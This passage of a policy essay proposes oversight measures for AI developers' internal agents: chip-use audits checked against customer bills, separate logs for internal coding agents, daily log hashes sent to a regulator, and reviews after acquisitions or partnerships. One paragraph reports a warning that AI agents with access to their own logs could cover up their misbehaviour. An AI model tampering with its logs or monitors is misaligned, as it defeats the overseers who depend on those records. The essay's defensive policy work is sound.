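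Someone would have to check it, and customers' bills offer a way to do so. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and reports that 45,000 of them serve customers. Its bills show that customers used 3 trillion tokens a day. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, or 86.4 million a day, that work needs

3,000,000 million ÷ 86.4 million ≈ 34,700 chips

The company would have to explain the other 10,300. Some might be spare capacity for busy hours, and others might be running internal agents. Financial auditors already examine revenue, so an AI auditor could start from the bills they have checked.

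The method detects only large shifts. If the estimate of tokens per chip is wrong by 10%, the result is wrong by about 3,500 chips, which could run 70,000 agents at 20 agents per chip. Companies could also disagree about how to categorize their computing use. For example, an agent that designs and then launches an experiment uses computing power for both internal work and training, so a regulator would have to define the categories in advance.

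Rivals could use a published breakdown to learn how heavily a company was investing in its next model. A confidential report to the regulator would largely avoid this, and the public version could give broad ranges a year later. The figures would reveal much less about how to speed up research than the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment would have.

A company might respond by moving its internal agents abroad. A training cluster is hard to relocate because it needs a lot of power, but 1,000 chips for agents would fit in an ordinary data center in almost any country. The duty should therefore cover all the chips that a corporate group owns or rents, wherever they are. SpaceX would find it much harder to move the company itself, because it has American military customers and a New York stock listing.

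### Separate logs for internal agents

A coding agent such as Grok Build may serve both outside programmers and the company's own engineers. Separate logs would let an inspector examine internal work without reading customers' code. Each entry could record the model version, the person or agent that started the task, the coding agent's permissions and every command it ran. Separate logs would also make an emergency order more practical, since the company could stop its internal agents without cutting off customers.

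At an integrated company, the agents may have access to the machines that store their logs. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. Storing a copy of the logs with an outside firm would help, but the copy would also be a valuable target for thieves.

A cheaper safeguard is to send the regulator a daily hash, a short code calculated from the whole log. The code doesn't reveal the log's contents, but changing even one word would produce a different code. If an inspector later asked for a particular day's log, the regulator could recalculate the code and see whether anyone had altered the log since. The method can't show that the log was complete to begin with. To check that, an inspector would need to compare the log with other evidence, such as network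 traffic or the records of the machines that ran the agents.

### A fresh assessment after an acquisition

When a developer buys a coding-tool firm, the firm's engineers may gain access to unreleased models, and the developer may gain access to the firm's data. In a new assessment, the developer could list who has gained access to what, which data is now used for training, and which outside suppliers no longer hold records. This would replace some of the information lost when an outside customer becomes part of the company. A regulator or licensed verifier should review the list, because merger authorities mainly look for harm to competition.

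An assessment could take longer than the purchase itself. SpaceX closed its purchase of Cursor 59 days after signing, while METR spent 78 days at Anthropic estimating the pace of the company's research. A regulator could let a purchase go ahead but keep the two companies' agents and unreleased models apart until the assessment was finished. The buyer would lose some of the benefit of the merger, but less than if the whole deal were postponed.

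A rule that required an assessment only for acquisitions would be easy to avoid. SpaceX and Cursor trained Grok 4.5 together before they merged, Google hired Windsurf's leaders without buying the company, and Google built AlphaEvolve itself. A better rule would require an assessment whenever a large new group of people or agents gains access to an unreleased model or a training cluster, whether through a purchase, a partnership, a hiring deal or an internal project.
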